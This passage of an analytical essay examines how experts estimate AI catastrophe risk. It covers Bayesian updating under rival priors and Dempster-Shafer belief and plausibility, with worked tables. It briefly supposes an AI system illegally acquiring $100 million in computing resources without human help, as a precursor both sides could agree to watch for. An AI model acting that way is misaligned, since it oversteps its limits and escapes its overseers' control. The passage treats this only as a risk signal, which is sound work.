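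Evidence corrects this only if the rival views make different predictions. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist consider the same two models of AI, a dangerous one with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and a safe one with a 1 percent risk. The pessimist gives the dangerous model a prior of 80 percent, and the optimist 20 percent. The table shows the overall risk each calculates after different kinds of evidence.

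| Evidence | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable under both models | 40% | 11% |
| 20 times as probable under the dangerous model | 49% | 42% |
| Pessimist finds it three times as probable under the dangerous model, optimist under the safe one | 46% | 5% |

The essay argues that most evidence about AI is like the evidence in the first and last rows. Another year without a catastrophe fits both views. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, someone in Yudkowsky's position might see a sign that AI abilities are growing faster than our control over them, while someone in Bostrom's might see a warning that will lead governments to act.

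The problem is familiar from climate science, where a prior uniform in S and one uniform in λ describe the same ignorance in two ways. Measurements removed most of that difference, and they may be able to do the same for AI. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged is true only if the dangerous model and the safe one give that record the same probability. A model with a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so such a record would almost rule out that model, apart from the observer selection effect.

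The definition of the catastrophe can also make a probability depend on the starting point. Nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" in any finite time, because people might recover later. Two analysts who choose different cut-offs for when a loss counts as permanent will estimate the probabilities of different events. This problem affects Bates's calculation, which includes permanent disempowerment, but not the tournament's question about extinction by 2100.

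To remedy this, the essay proposes that people with rival views agree in advance on an observable precursor and what it would mean. One example would be an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million in computing resources without human help. If both sides agree that this would be much more probable under the dangerous model, it belongs in the second row of the table, and their estimates will move in the same direction. Nuclear regulators use near misses in a similar way, and have the advantage of plant models that already link each near miss to core damage.

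### Belief and plausibility

Someone who says the risk is 25 percent may have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Curry recommended for climate sensitivity.

Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A probability estimate based on the three sides seen would be 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the person doesn't know.

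For AI, an expert would divide 100 percent between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Suppose one expert assigns 15 percent to evidence for a catastrophe, another assigns 20 percent, and both assign the rest to evidence against it. If their evidence is independent, we can multiply these weights. The weight for agreement on a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and the weight for agreement against one is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so the belief in a catastrophe is 3 percent and the plausibility is 3 + 29, or 32 percent. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent.

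| What the experts' remaining 85 and 80 percent means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The table supports Lohn's main point because the same 15 and 20 percent can express very different states of knowledge. It may also help locate disagreements. Lohn shows that the concerned group and the sceptics, whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250, could in principle see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They would then disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. No one has yet asked them the extra questions that would show whether this is the case.

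The method needs at least as much judgment as estimating a single probability. Someone has to choose the rule for combining the experts' beliefs, and Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results. Assuming that the experts are independent is especially risky. If ten experts were each 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and had no view on the remaining 85 percent, a rule that assumes independence would put their combined belief at 80 percent. But if they had all read the same articles, each would add almost no new evidence. Lohn suggests a different rule for such cases, which works more like an average.

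Converting back to a single probability requires another choice, about how to treat the ignorance. Lohn leaves it out and divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. With 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance, this gives 25 percent. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50 percent. An official who needs an expected cost has to choose between these figures with almost no evidence to go on.

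Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively on AI. But a plausibility of 100 percent can mean only that nobody has evidence against a danger, so a government that treated plausibility as a measure of risk would worry most about poorly understood subjects.
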